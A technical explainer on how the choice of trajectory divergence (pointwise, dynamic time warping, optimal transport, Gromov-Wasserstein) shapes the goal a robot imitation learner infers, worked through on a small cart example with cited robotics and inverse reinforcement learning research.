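# How the choice of trajectory divergence shapes the goal an imitator infers

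## Imitation, reward inference and what an inferred goal means

Imitation learning is a family of methods by which a machine, most often a robot, learns a skill from examples of someone performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to program. The machine receives a recording of an expert performing the task, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour until it resembles the recording. This requires a measure of resemblance, such as a trajectory divergence, which is a number for how different two movements are. The choice of divergence determines which differences count as mistakes and so, in effect, what the machine infers the task to be.

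*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang et al., 2025) opens with the example of a video in which a robot arm has to push a water bottle with a stick. The arm does nothing useful for a long stretch, then picks up the stick and pushes the bottle. A second robot learning the task from this video alone would have to infer whether the pause, the pace, the order of the two actions and the gripper's exact route are each part of the goal.

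Most people would keep the order, since the arm has to hold the stick before it can push with it, and would drop the pause. They rely on what they know about sticks and bottles, because the frames don't show which features are essential and which are accidental. The pause would be essential in a different task, such as gluing two parts together, where the robot has to hold them still until the glue sets. A wide arc on the way to the bottle might be the operator's habit, or it might keep the stick clear of a glass.

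There is evidence that the pace of a recorded demonstration often reflects the operator more than the task. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, note that people move a robot more slowly through a remote-control interface than they move a handheld gripper, that novices hesitate where experienced operators do not, and that robots trained on such recordings are slow too. They kept the path of each recording but sped up its timing and removed the pauses. With this data and a controller built to track the faster motion, a robot stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded just as often, in 29 of 30 trials, so the operator's pace was evidently not part of the task. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a standard survey, include the general problem, "What should we imitate?",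 among the questions every designer has to answer.

### The basic terms

A trajectory is the sequence of states or observations an agent passes through, one per time step. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) also includes the actions, and writes a trajectory as τ = (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, x_T), where x is a state and u is an action. A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produces for the learner to imitate. It sometimes includes actions, such as motor commands, but a video contains only images. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes.

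A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning searches largely by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. This requires someone to supply the reward, and imitation is supposed to spare the designer that step.

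### How machines imitate

The most direct method is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to output the expert's recorded actions. The designer picks a loss function, such as the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, and minimises it over the data. Its known weakness is drift, in which small errors carry the robot into situations the expert never visited, where the data give no guidance and the errors grow.

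Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour, then looks for a policy that does well under that reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from behavioural cloning with a car that has to cross a city quickly. A behavioural clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no guidance at a junction the expert never reached. An IRL system might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on any street.

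The third method computes an imitation reward by comparing each attempt with the demonstration, here a video. A program scores every step of the attempt, and a reinforcement learner tries to raise the total. This suits the stick-and-bottle case because the video contains no actions to clone. Huey and colleagues count the method as a form of IRL, but it helps to distinguish it from ordinary IRL, in which the algorithm searches among many reward functions. With an imitation reward, the designer has already settled most of that search by choosing the divergence.

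### Why behaviour alone does not settle the goal

If the pausing video is the only evidence and every attempt lasts equally long, several different rewards make the demonstration optimal. One is a reward of 1 for having the bottle at its target in the last frame. Another is a reward for first holding the stick and later moving the bottle. A third is a reward for being exactly where the demonstrator was at every second, including during the pause. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because then all behaviours are equally good.

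These reward functions all make the video optimal, but they favour different behaviour in most other situations. If the second robot starts with the stick already in its gripper, the first reward favours pushing at once or at any time before the end, while the third favours waiting out the pause. The video does rule out some candidates, such as a reward for getting the bottle to its target early, because the pause wastes time. But ruling these out hardly improves the inference, because an algorithm that assumes a flawless expert then has to assign some value to the pause itself.

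In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under many reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates its causes. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, and rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Designers can deal with both fairly easily. The serious cause is that the same behaviour may be optimal under two substantively different rewards.

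More footage of the same kind does not help identify the reward, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour is known to leave it undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) start from this result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They prove that, with entropy regularisation (where the expert's choices keep some randomness), one can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the expert pursue it in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. A single video of a stick and a bottle shows only one environment and one discount factor.

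Choosing among rewards that fit the data equally well therefore requires an assumption. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. The later maximum-entropy methods choose the least committal reward consistent with the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the common response as adding constraints or assumptions until a single reward function fits. Sometimes the software determines which reward is returned without anyone having decided how it should choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a solver may return a degenerate reward, depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule.

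There may be no obvious neutral rule for choosing among the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, examine a popular candidate that gives equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. Some policies are optimal under a larger share of those functions than others, so the rule favours certain behaviours before any expert behaviour is observed. This matters in practice, they write, because rewards that fit the same behaviour "generalize differently" once the surroundings change.

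A trajectory divergence also selects among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, but it does so earlier. For example, a designer who chooses to ignore pauses rules out every reward that assigns a value to pausing.

### What "the goal the imitator infers" means

Here, an imitator's "goal" means the set of trajectories that get a perfect score, together with the ranking of all the others from best to worst. Anyone can work out both from the scoring rule, so the definition does not depend on the imitator having intentions.

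The set of perfect imitations depends on which differences from the demonstration the divergence ignores. For example, a pause in the demonstration is part of the inferred goal if and only if cutting it out of a trajectory raises the divergence above zero, regardless of what the designer intended.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) drew a similar distinction in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* when they asked what a task is. Their answers include a set of acceptable policies and a partial ordering over trajectories, and they explain why specifying only the best behaviour is not enough. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, the instruction to reach the goal quickly does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square. Both fall short of the best behaviour, but most people would strongly prefer the second agent.

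Two divergences can agree on what counts as a perfect imitation and still rank imperfect attempts differently. Suppose two divergences compare gripper positions over 100 steps, one by adding up the distances and the other by taking the largest. Both are zero only for an exact copy. Attempt A stays 1 cm from the demonstrated route the whole way. Attempt B is exact except when the gripper should close on the stick, where it is 10 cm off for one step. The sum is 100 for A and 10 for B, so it ranks B as the better imitation, although B has probably missed the stick. The largest distance is 1 for A and 10 for B, so it ranks A as better.

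The definition has limits. When outcomes depend on chance, a learner weighs scores by their probabilities, so the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. A policy may also fail to maximise its score because training got stuck. A robot that stands still might have a scoring rule that favours standing still, or it might have learned badly, and telling these apart takes an experiment.

### Why the ranking governs generalization

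If the learner can perform a trajectory with a perfect score, and training finds it, the rest of the ranking does not affect the final behaviour. If the learner cannot perform such a trajectory, the ranking alone determines which of the trajectories it can perform is best.

This happens whenever conditions differ from the recording in a way that affects the divergence. From a new starting position, the arm can head straight for the stick or join the demonstrated route first. An arm half as fast as the demonstrator's, given the same amount of time, can follow the whole route and run out of time before the bottle moves, or it can cut corners and finish. If a box is in the way, the arm can take a long detour or stop short. Someone who knew the purpose of the task could say which compromise is better in each case, but the learner has only the divergence score to go by.

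Learners often cannot replicate the expert everywhere. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies such learners and gives several reasons. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to at a junction. A humanoid robot has different proportions from a person. Even two robots of the same make and model differ through wear and manufacturing flaws. A better algorithm or more computation does not reduce the resulting error, so the learner will make some mistakes, and it matters which ones. The paper's approach guards against the worst case over a class of possible rewards. A fixed divergence lacks this protection because it sets the penalty for every mistake in advance.

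The choice of divergence will not always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it is often unnecessary to find the one true reward, because all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome. By the same reasoning, two divergences that rank the same achievable trajectory first favour the same behaviour, even if they rank the other trajectories differently. Experiments are needed to find out how common this is.

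### What the three families compare

Pointwise divergences compare the learner with the video at matching times, so the learner's fifth second is compared with the video's fifth second. A robot that skips the pause and goes straight for the stick therefore counts as wrong at nearly every moment, even if its movements are otherwise identical.

Time-warped divergences, of which dynamic time warping (DTW) is the best known, can stretch or squeeze time before comparing trajectories, as long as the steps stay in order. The long pause can shrink to a single moment without increasing the divergence, but picking up the stick after pushing the bottle still counts as an error.

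Transport-based divergences, built on optimal transport (OT), treat each trajectory as a collection of states and measure the least total movement needed to turn one collection into the other. The basic version ignores the order of the states. The pause still affects the result, because it adds many nearly identical frames, and a learner that never waits has nothing close to match them with. The measure is therefore sensitive to dwell time, which is how long the arm stays at or near each state.

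Someone watching the stick-and-bottle video would be unlikely to describe the task in the first or third of these ways, but both descriptions are in regular use, usually with modifications.

### A choice often made for convenience

One reason is that designers often pick a measure because it is standard, easy to compute or mathematically tractable. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note that the quality of imitation "can be measured in different ways", and they call one measure natural because an identity ties it to the training loss they analyse. That is a sound reason to use the measure in a proof, but it has nothing to do with what the expert wanted. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) asks which actions make one arm behave like another "given that a measure of similarity d is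 defined", which assumes that the harder half of the problem, defining d, is already solved.

The choice of divergence can have large consequences even when timing is not the issue. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) found that when demonstrations solve a task in several distinct ways, common methods often blend the solutions incorrectly because of their choice of loss function. If half the experts pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a blend of the two runs into the tree. Their result is an analogy rather than direct evidence about pace or order, because they compare distributions of states and actions, whereas a trajectory divergence compares two individual trajectories.

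Some roboticists have long treated the measure as a statement about the goal. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2003), in *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, wrote that the metric determines which aspects of the observed behaviour the imitator has to match. Billard et al. (2004) tried to derive the metric from the demonstrations, on the view that the features worth imitating are those that stay constant over time. Huey and colleagues also state explicitly what tasks like the stick and bottle require before they propose a reward. They say the learner should reach the subgoals in the right order and score higher for reaching more of them, but should not need precise timing.

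## Three ways to compare trajectories, worked through on one example

A trajectory divergence pairs up the steps of two trajectories, measures the distance between the two states in each pair, called the ground cost, and adds up the results. Pointwise, time-warped and transport-based divergences can all use the same ground cost, but they differ in which pairings they allow. An example small enough to work out by hand shows how much the allowed pairings matter.

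A cart runs on a straight track with stops numbered 0 to 3. The ground cost between positions x and y is |x − y|, the number of stops from one to the other. In the demonstration, the cart moves forward one stop at a time and then waits at stop 3. Three imitation attempts each go wrong in a different way.

| Trajectory | Position at steps 1 to 5 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | Goes to stop 3 and waits |
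| Late | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | Makes the same trip, one step behind |
| Short | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 | Leaves on time but halts at stop 2 |
| Scrambled | 0, 3, 3, 2, 1 | Visits the same stops in another order |

The cart can pass several stops in one step, as it must in Scrambled. If the demonstrator wanted the cart to end at stop 3, only Late succeeds.

### The pointwise sum

The simplest rule pairs steps that have the same number:

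P(x, y) = c(x₁, y₁) + c(x₂, y₂) + … + c(x_T, y_T)

Here x is the learner's trajectory, y is the demonstration, c is the ground cost and T is the number of steps, which must be the same for both trajectories. Mean squared error is the same sum with squared distance as the ground cost, divided by T.

Late is one stop behind at steps 2, 3 and 4, so its pointwise sum is 3. Short is exact for three steps and then one stop away for two, so its sum is 2. Scrambled has a sum of 6. Short therefore ranks first, although it is the only attempt that never reaches stop 3.

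A longer track widens the gap. If the demonstration went to stop 30 and waited one extra step there, leaving one step late would give a divergence of 30, because the cart would be one stop behind for the whole trip. Halting at stop 29 would still give a divergence of only 2.

### Dynamic time warping

DTW lets one step of either trajectory pair with several steps of the other. An alignment is a list of pairs (i, j), each of which puts learner step i with demonstration step j. It has to start with the two first steps and end with the two last steps. From one pair to the next, i goes up by one, or j does, or both do, so the alignment never runs backwards and never skips a step. DTW is the cost of the cheapest alignment:

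DTW(x, y) = minimum over alignments of the sum of c(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs (i, j)

Two five-step trajectories already have 321 possible alignments, and the number grows exponentially with length. A program can avoid trying them all by filling in a table. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, give the standard recursion:

R(i, j) = c(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min{R(i−1, j−1), R(i−1, j), R(i, j−1)}

Each entry R(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i learner steps with the first j demonstration steps. The program sets R(0, 0) to zero and the rest of the border to infinity, which forces every alignment to begin at (1, 1). The bottom right entry is the answer. For Scrambled, the table looks like this, with the learner's positions down the side and the demonstration's along the top:

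| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **2** | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **1** | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The third entry in the second row compares the learner at 3 with the demonstration at 2, a difference of 1. The smallest of the three neighbouring entries (above, left, and diagonally above left) is also 1, and adding the two gives 2.

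Stretching time reduces Scrambled's distance from the demonstration only slightly, from 6 pointwise to 5, because its stops are in the wrong order. The last pair alone contributes 2, since Scrambled ends at stop 1 and the demonstration ends at stop 3.

Late has a divergence of 0. Its two steps at stop 0 both pair with the demonstration's single step there, and its single step at stop 3 pairs with both of the demonstration's last steps. Short still has a divergence of 2, because each of the demonstration's two steps at stop 3 must be paired with a step in Short, and Short gets no closer than stop 2.

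Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024) chose DTW over mean squared error in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* so that a robot that follows the right path at a different speed would have no error. They think accuracy in space usually matters more than speed.

A pause can still increase the DTW distance, because repeating a step adds nothing to the distance only where the two trajectories match exactly. Jain (2019), in *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant*, points out that many papers, including an earlier one by Jain, wrongly describe DTW as invariant to changes of speed. With squared differences, the sequences (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are at distance zero from each other, but their squared DTW distances to (0, 2) are 1 and 2 respectively.

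In the cart example, suppose the demonstrator had waited at stop 3 for ten steps instead of two. Late's DTW distance would still be 0, but Short's would rise from 2 to 10. Every step of the wait adds to the distance of a learner that misses the stop, while one that reaches it can skip the wait without penalty. DTW therefore gives more weight to places where the demonstrator lingered, whether or not those places were important.

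Jain's remedy is to collapse every run of repeated values to a single value before computing DTW. Late then scores 0, Short 1 and Scrambled 4, however long the pauses are. Jain used this version to classify time series by their nearest neighbour and found error rates practically equivalent to those of ordinary DTW. The extra weight that ordinary DTW puts on pauses evidently made little difference to classification, though this may not hold for imitation.

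### Soft-DTW

DTW is awkward for training a neural network. A small change in the learner's trajectory can make a different alignment the cheapest one, and the gradient, which tells the network how to improve, then jumps. Cuturi and Blondel replaced the minimum in the recursion with a soft minimum:

softmin{a₁, …, a_k} = −σ log(e^(−a₁/σ) + … + e^(−a_k/σ))

The smoothing parameter σ (γ in the original paper) is a positive number. Every alignment now contributes to the result, and those with the smallest total distance contribute most. Computation time is still proportional to the product of the two trajectories' lengths. As σ approaches zero, the result approaches ordinary DTW.

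Smoothing also changes which trajectory scores best. Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020), in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, proved that soft-DTW can be negative and that, with a squared-distance ground cost, an exact copy never has the lowest value. For the two-step demonstration (0, 1), with σ = 1 and half the squared difference as ground cost, an exact copy scores −0.79, while the trajectory (0.25, 0.75) scores −0.86. A learner that minimised soft-DTW would aim for a slightly flattened version of the movement. Blondel and colleagues note that the effect can be useful for removing noise.

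They correct it by subtracting what each trajectory scores against itself:

D(x, y) = softDTW(x, y) − ½ softDTW(x, x) − ½ softDTW(y, y)

For one-dimensional trajectories with |x − y| as the ground cost, they proved that D is never negative and is zero only when the two trajectories are identical. For squared distances, they proved only that an exact copy is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *Soft-MSM* (2026), which proposes another smoothed alignment measure, repeats the criticism of soft-DTW and presents the same formula as the remedy.

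The correction also removes the property for which many people choose DTW, its tolerance of differences in timing. Only identical trajectories now score zero, so a learner that waits one step longer than the demonstrator is penalized. For (0, 1) against (0, 1, 1), ordinary DTW is 0, while the corrected divergence with σ = 1 is about 0.38. The penalty shrinks as σ does. Abyaneh and colleagues justify their choice by a property of DTW but train with soft-DTW, for which the property holds only approximately.

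### Optimal transport

OT spreads mass equally over the steps of each trajectory, and the states with their masses form a heap. If the learner's trajectory has n steps and the demonstration has m, each learner step has mass 1/n and each demonstration step has mass 1/m, so both heaps have a total mass of 1. A transport plan is a table whose entry Γᵢⱼ gives the amount of mass that moves from learner step i to demonstration step j. Its rows have to add up to 1/n and its columns to 1/m. OT is the cost of the cheapest plan:

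OT(x, y) = minimum over plans Γ of the sum of Γᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all i and j

The step numbers in this formula are only labels, so renumbering the learner's steps would leave the cost unchanged. This is why the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) calls the heap a "bag of states".

On a straight track with ground cost |x − y|, sorting both sets of positions and pairing them from smallest to largest gives a minimum-cost plan. Scrambled sorts to (0, 1, 2, 3, 3), the same as the demonstration, so its cost is 0. Late has one step too many at stop 0 and one too few at stop 3, so its cost is 3 if each step has a mass of 1. Short's cost is 2. With a mass of 1/5 per step, all the costs are a fifth as large.

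This shortcut doesn't work in more than one dimension. Exact solvers treat the problem as a linear programme, and their running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. Most imitation systems use a faster approximation, the Sinkhorn algorithm, which favours spreading each step's mass over several partners and rescales the table until its rows and columns have the right totals. As with soft-DTW, the distance between a trajectory and an exact copy is then no longer zero. A similar correction exists, but Zhu and colleagues report that many methods leave it out.

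### Three rankings of the same attempts

| | Pointwise | DTW | OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrambled | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Each divergence ranks a different attempt first. A learner limited to these three attempts would halt early under the pointwise sum, arrive late under DTW, and jump to stop 3 and then wander back under OT.

The divergences also differ in how many trajectories count as perfect imitations. Among five-step trajectories that start at stop 0, only the demonstration has a pointwise cost of zero. DTW is zero for the four trajectories that visit stops 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order and spend the extra step at one of them. OT is zero for twelve trajectories, since the cart may visit the remaining stops in any order.

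The cart's physical limits may rule out some of these trajectories. If it could move only one stop per step, eleven of the twelve would be impossible, and the demonstration would again be the only one with an OT cost of zero. A divergence that ignores order may therefore do no harm in a task where the physical set-up forces the order.

### What each divergence ignores

| Change to the learner's trajectory | Pointwise | DTW | OT |
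|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: the whole trip takes twice as long | Not defined, because the lengths differ | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Pauses: a longer or shorter wait at a stop on the route | Counts it | Ignores it | Counts it |
| Order: the same stops in another order | Counts it | Counts it | Ignores it |
| Route: stops that the demonstration never visits | Counts it | Counts it | Counts it |
| Location: the whole trip shifted along the track | Counts it | Counts it | Counts it |

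The entries describe changes to an otherwise perfect copy of the demonstrator's trajectory. A cart that does everything at half speed, (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3), spends the same share of its time at each stop as the demonstrator did, so its OT cost is zero. A cart that waits longer at only one stop, or that starts late and has a fixed amount of time, changes those shares, so OT counts the difference in dwell time as an error.

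Late repeats the first frame and so runs one step behind. In the cart example, OT penalises this delay as much as the pointwise sum does, yet researchers sometimes describe OT as insensitive to time in general. Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2023), who trained a four-fingered robot hand from a single demonstration per task, write in *See to Touch* that OT compares behaviours "in a time-invariant manner". They expect OT to penalise the same kind of delay only lightly, because it can match neighbouring frames.

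The size of the penalty depends on the route. Late's heap has one step at the start that the demonstration's heap has at the end. If the ground cost is a true distance and each step has a mass of 1, the OT cost is exactly the distance from the first state to the last. The pointwise cost is the length of the whole route. The two are equal on a straight track, but the OT cost is lower on a winding route and zero on a route that ends where it began. The penalty per step is small in a long recording, as Guzey and colleagues say, but the penalty grows with each further step of delay.

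If both carts only move forwards along a straight track, OT and the pointwise sum always agree, because the steps are already sorted by position. OT gives a lower value only when a trajectory turns back or, in more dimensions, bends.

Guzey and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem, that OT ignores order. When they matched all frames of the robot's attempt with all frames of the demonstration, the robot succeeded in 18 of 60 trials across six tasks. When they matched only its last ten frames with the demonstration's final frame, it succeeded in 44 of 60. They attribute the lower success rate to matches between frames from different stages of the task, such as the robot's starting frames and the expert's ending frames. That is plausible, but matching only the end also removes any penalty for taking a different route, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of these mismatches.

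Some versions of OT tolerate pauses better. Partial OT moves only a set fraction of the mass and leaves the rest unmatched. If it can leave out one step in five, the divergence is 0 for Late, 1 for Short and 0 for Scrambled. It no longer counts the spare step at stop 0, but it also ignores the order of the steps.

### A time window between pointwise matching and transport

Pointwise matching and OT are two ends of a scale. A designer can allow OT to move mass from learner step i to demonstration step j only if the step numbers differ by at most k. With k = 0, every step must pair with its counterpart, which gives the pointwise sum. With a large enough k, the restriction has no effect. Zhu and colleagues describe this kind of restriction in TemporalOT, a method for computing imitation rewards.

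The same restriction works for DTW, which also becomes the pointwise sum when k = 0. The table gives the costs for both, again with a mass of 1 per step.

| Window k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, OT | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Short, OT | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrambled, OT | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Late, DTW | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, DTW | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrambled, DTW | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a window of one step, OT can swap Scrambled's third and fourth steps, which lowers the divergence by 2. Scrambled's last step, at stop 1, matches the demonstration's second step, three steps earlier, so the divergence reaches zero only at k = 3. Under OT, Short ranks first for windows of 0 and 1, ties with Scrambled at 2, and ranks below it at 3. Changing only the width of the window therefore changes which attempt is best.

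Late's divergence under OT is 3 whatever the window, because it is already 3 without one. A wider window allows OT to rearrange more steps, but it cannot remove the surplus step at stop 0. Zhu and colleagues report that moderate windows tolerate modest differences in speed. This can be true for routes that bend or turn back, but it is false for a plain delay on a straight route. DTW reduces Late's divergence to zero with a window of only one step, because it can pair one step with two.

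Some methods make OT sensitive to order without a window, by matching transitions (pairs of consecutive states) instead of single states. For the cart, the demonstration consists of the transitions 0→1, 1→2, 2→3 and 3→3. If the cost between two transitions is the distance between their starts plus the distance between their ends, the total cost is 6 for Scrambled, 6 for Late and 3 for Short. Scrambled no longer counts as perfect, because moving from 3 to 2 differs from moving from 2 to 3. But Late still ranks below Short, so matching transitions restores some sensitivity to order without making OT more tolerant of delay.

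### Comparing distances within each trajectory

All the divergences so far need a ground cost between a learner state and a demonstration state. Sometimes there is no sensible way to define one, for instance when the demonstration is a video and the learner's state is a pair of coordinates, or when the two bodies have different joints. Gromov-Wasserstein, a relative of OT, instead compares distances within one trajectory with distances within the other:

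GW(x, y) = minimum over plans Γ of the sum of |d(xᵢ, xₖ) − d(yⱼ, yₗ)|² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ over all i, j, k and l

If learner step i pairs with demonstration step j, and k with l, the cost is low when the learner's states at steps i and k are as far apart as the demonstrator's states at steps j and l. Each trajectory's space can have its own distance d, so the comparison doesn't require a distance between a pixel image and a coordinate.

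*Aligning Time Series on Incomparable Spaces* (Cohen, Luise and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gromov-DTW, which uses the same comparison but replaces transport plans with DTW's ordered alignments. The algorithm starts from some alignment, uses it to compute a cost for every pair of steps, runs ordinary DTW on those costs to get a new alignment, and repeats. The paper does not prove that this always finds the best alignment, but in its example the algorithm found it within a handful of rounds.

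Both measures ignore any change that preserves all the distances within a trajectory, such as a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The trajectory (3, 2, 1, 0, 0), in which the cart runs along the track in the opposite direction, has a divergence of 11 from the demonstration under either the pointwise sum or DTW, but 0 under Gromov-DTW. Gromov-DTW ignores everything the table above lists for DTW, plus location and direction. Gromov-Wasserstein adds the same two to the list for OT, which can have odd effects. Late's positions, in sorted order, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, which is the mirror image of the demonstration's 0, 1, 2, 3, 3. Late therefore has a divergence of 0 under Gromov-Wasserstein, compared with 3 under OT, because of this symmetry and not because the measure tolerates delay. Scrambled also has a divergence of 0 under Gromov-Wasserstein.

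Cohen and colleagues tested their measure, Gromov-DTW, on imitation in a spiral maze. The agent had an accurate model of its own movement and adjusted its policy to reduce the divergence between its predicted trajectory and the expert's. In one version, the agent and expert moved in the same two-dimensional plane and started close together. Averaged over 20 runs, training with Gromov-DTW and with ordinary DTW both recovered the expert's spiral, with no visible difference between the routes.

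In the other version, the demonstration was a video of a car driving through a spiral, shrunk to images of 32 by 32 pixels, while the agent still moved in the plane. Ordinary DTW does not apply in this case, but with Gromov-DTW the agent learned to follow the spiral without ever seeing a trajectory in its own coordinates. This is good evidence that the shape of a movement can carry over between very different representations, but weaker evidence about the inferred goal, because the paper reports the divergence and a picture of the route for one maze, with no separate measure of success.

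In the same paper, the researchers trained a model with Gromov-DTW to draw handwritten digits. Its digits had better shapes than those from a model trained with DTW, but they came out rotated and mirrored because Gromov-DTW ignores rotation and reflection. This matters for digits because a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee for imitation with Gromov-Wasserstein. If the learner's world is a rotated, reflected or otherwise distance-preserving copy of the expert's, with matching rewards and physics, then minimising the measure gives a policy that is a distance-preserving copy of an optimal one, though not necessarily optimal itself.

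Their experiments show both possibilities. In a mirrored maze, every distance-preserving copy of a good policy was also good, and the agent learned to reach the goal from one demonstration. In another experiment, a simulated two-legged walker imitated a simulated cheetah that ran forwards. The walker learned to move either forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed. Both directions fit the demonstration equally well under Gromov-Wasserstein, but the task was to move forwards.

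Fickinger and colleagues observe that running several seeds can make it possible to find the optimal policy. Someone still has to recognise which run that is, so part of the goal must come from outside the demonstration. They also state that their measure ignores the order of the steps, and they suggest DTW-based measures, including Gromov-DTW, for future work. Gromov-DTW would account for order but not direction, because a walk and its reflection have the same internal distances.

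### Every invariance depends on the ground cost

The table of invariances describes how each divergence treats states with a nonzero ground cost between them. If the ground cost between two different states is zero, all the divergences treat them as the same state.

Suppose the only sensor on the track detects whether the cart is at stop 3. The ground cost is then 1 if one cart is at stop 3 and the other isn't, and 0 otherwise. The demonstration looks like (no, no, no, yes, yes), and the costs become:

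| | Pointwise | DTW | OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrambled | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The pointwise sum now ranks Late first, although it tolerates delay no better than before. Late's sum was high earlier because it was one stop behind for most of the trip, which the sensor cannot detect. A designer who cared only about reaching stop 3 could fix the ranking this way without changing the timing rule. OT still ranks Scrambled first because it ignores the order in which the cart is at or away from stop 3.

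A ground cost can also remove an invariance. Fickinger and colleagues mention adding the time step to the state to distinguish two visits to the same place. If the ground cost counts each step of time difference the same as one stop on the track, Late scores 3 under DTW and Scrambled scores 6 under OT, the same as under the pointwise sum. The pairing rules still permit stretching and reordering, but these no longer lower the total.

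With video, the ground cost usually compares features that a neural network extracts from each frame, so it is harder to know which differences the cost doesn't capture. If the network produces nearly the same features whether the gripper is holding a stick or hovering next to it, none of the three families will reliably make the learner pick up the stick. Zhu and colleagues call the ground cost a modelling choice and show that changing it changes the transport plan between the same two heaps.

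On four of their robot-hand tasks, Guzey and colleagues kept the OT matching rule and changed only the network that turned images into features. Average success ranged from 4 out of 10 to 7.75 out of 10, depending on the network. The same network also gave the policy its view of the scene, so the ground cost may account for only part of that difference. An experiment meant to compare matching rules has to hold the features fixed, or differences in the results may come from the features.

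## How a matching rule becomes a reward, and where it provably fails

A divergence gives one number for a whole attempt, but a reinforcement learner needs a number for every step so that it can find out which actions helped. The usual method keeps the matching behind the divergence and charges each learner step its own share of the cost:

rᵢ = −(Γ\*ᵢ₁ c(xᵢ, y₁) + Γ\*ᵢ₂ c(xᵢ, y₂) + … + Γ\*ᵢₘ c(xᵢ, yₘ))

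Here Γ\* is the optimal transport plan, xᵢ is the learner's state at step i, and y₁ to yₘ are the demonstration's states. For DTW, Γ\* has a 1 for every pair in the optimal alignment and a 0 elsewhere.

Training then runs in a loop. The policy acts for one full episode. A program computes the ground cost between every learner frame and every demonstration frame, solves for the plan, and gives each step its reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy.

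In *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, Papagiannis and Li (2020) show that the rewards in an episode add up to minus the divergence, so a learner that maximises its total reward also minimises the divergence.

However, the total cost doesn't determine how that cost is spread over the steps. In the cart example, if each step has a mass of 1, the OT cost between Late (0, 0, 1, 2, 3) and the demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3, 3) is 3. One optimal plan moves the spare step at stop 0 to stop 3, so that step has a reward of −3 and the others have 0. Another optimal plan moves three steps by one stop each, so those three steps each have a reward of −1 and the others have 0.

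The difference matters if the designer transforms the rewards afterwards. Zhu and colleagues describe OTR, a method that replaces each reward r with an exponential, such as 5 exp(T r), where T is the number of steps. With that formula, Late's total is 20.2 under the first plan and 15.5 under the second. Short (0, 1, 2, 2, 2), which ends one stop early, can score 18.7, so Late ranks above or below it depending on which plan the solver returns.

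Discounting also makes the learner's objective differ from the divergence. With a discount factor of 0.9, which Huey and colleagues use for their robot-arm tasks, an error at step 21 counts only 12% as much as the same error at step 1. The learner therefore has more reason to avoid early errors than late ones, regardless of how the divergence weights them.

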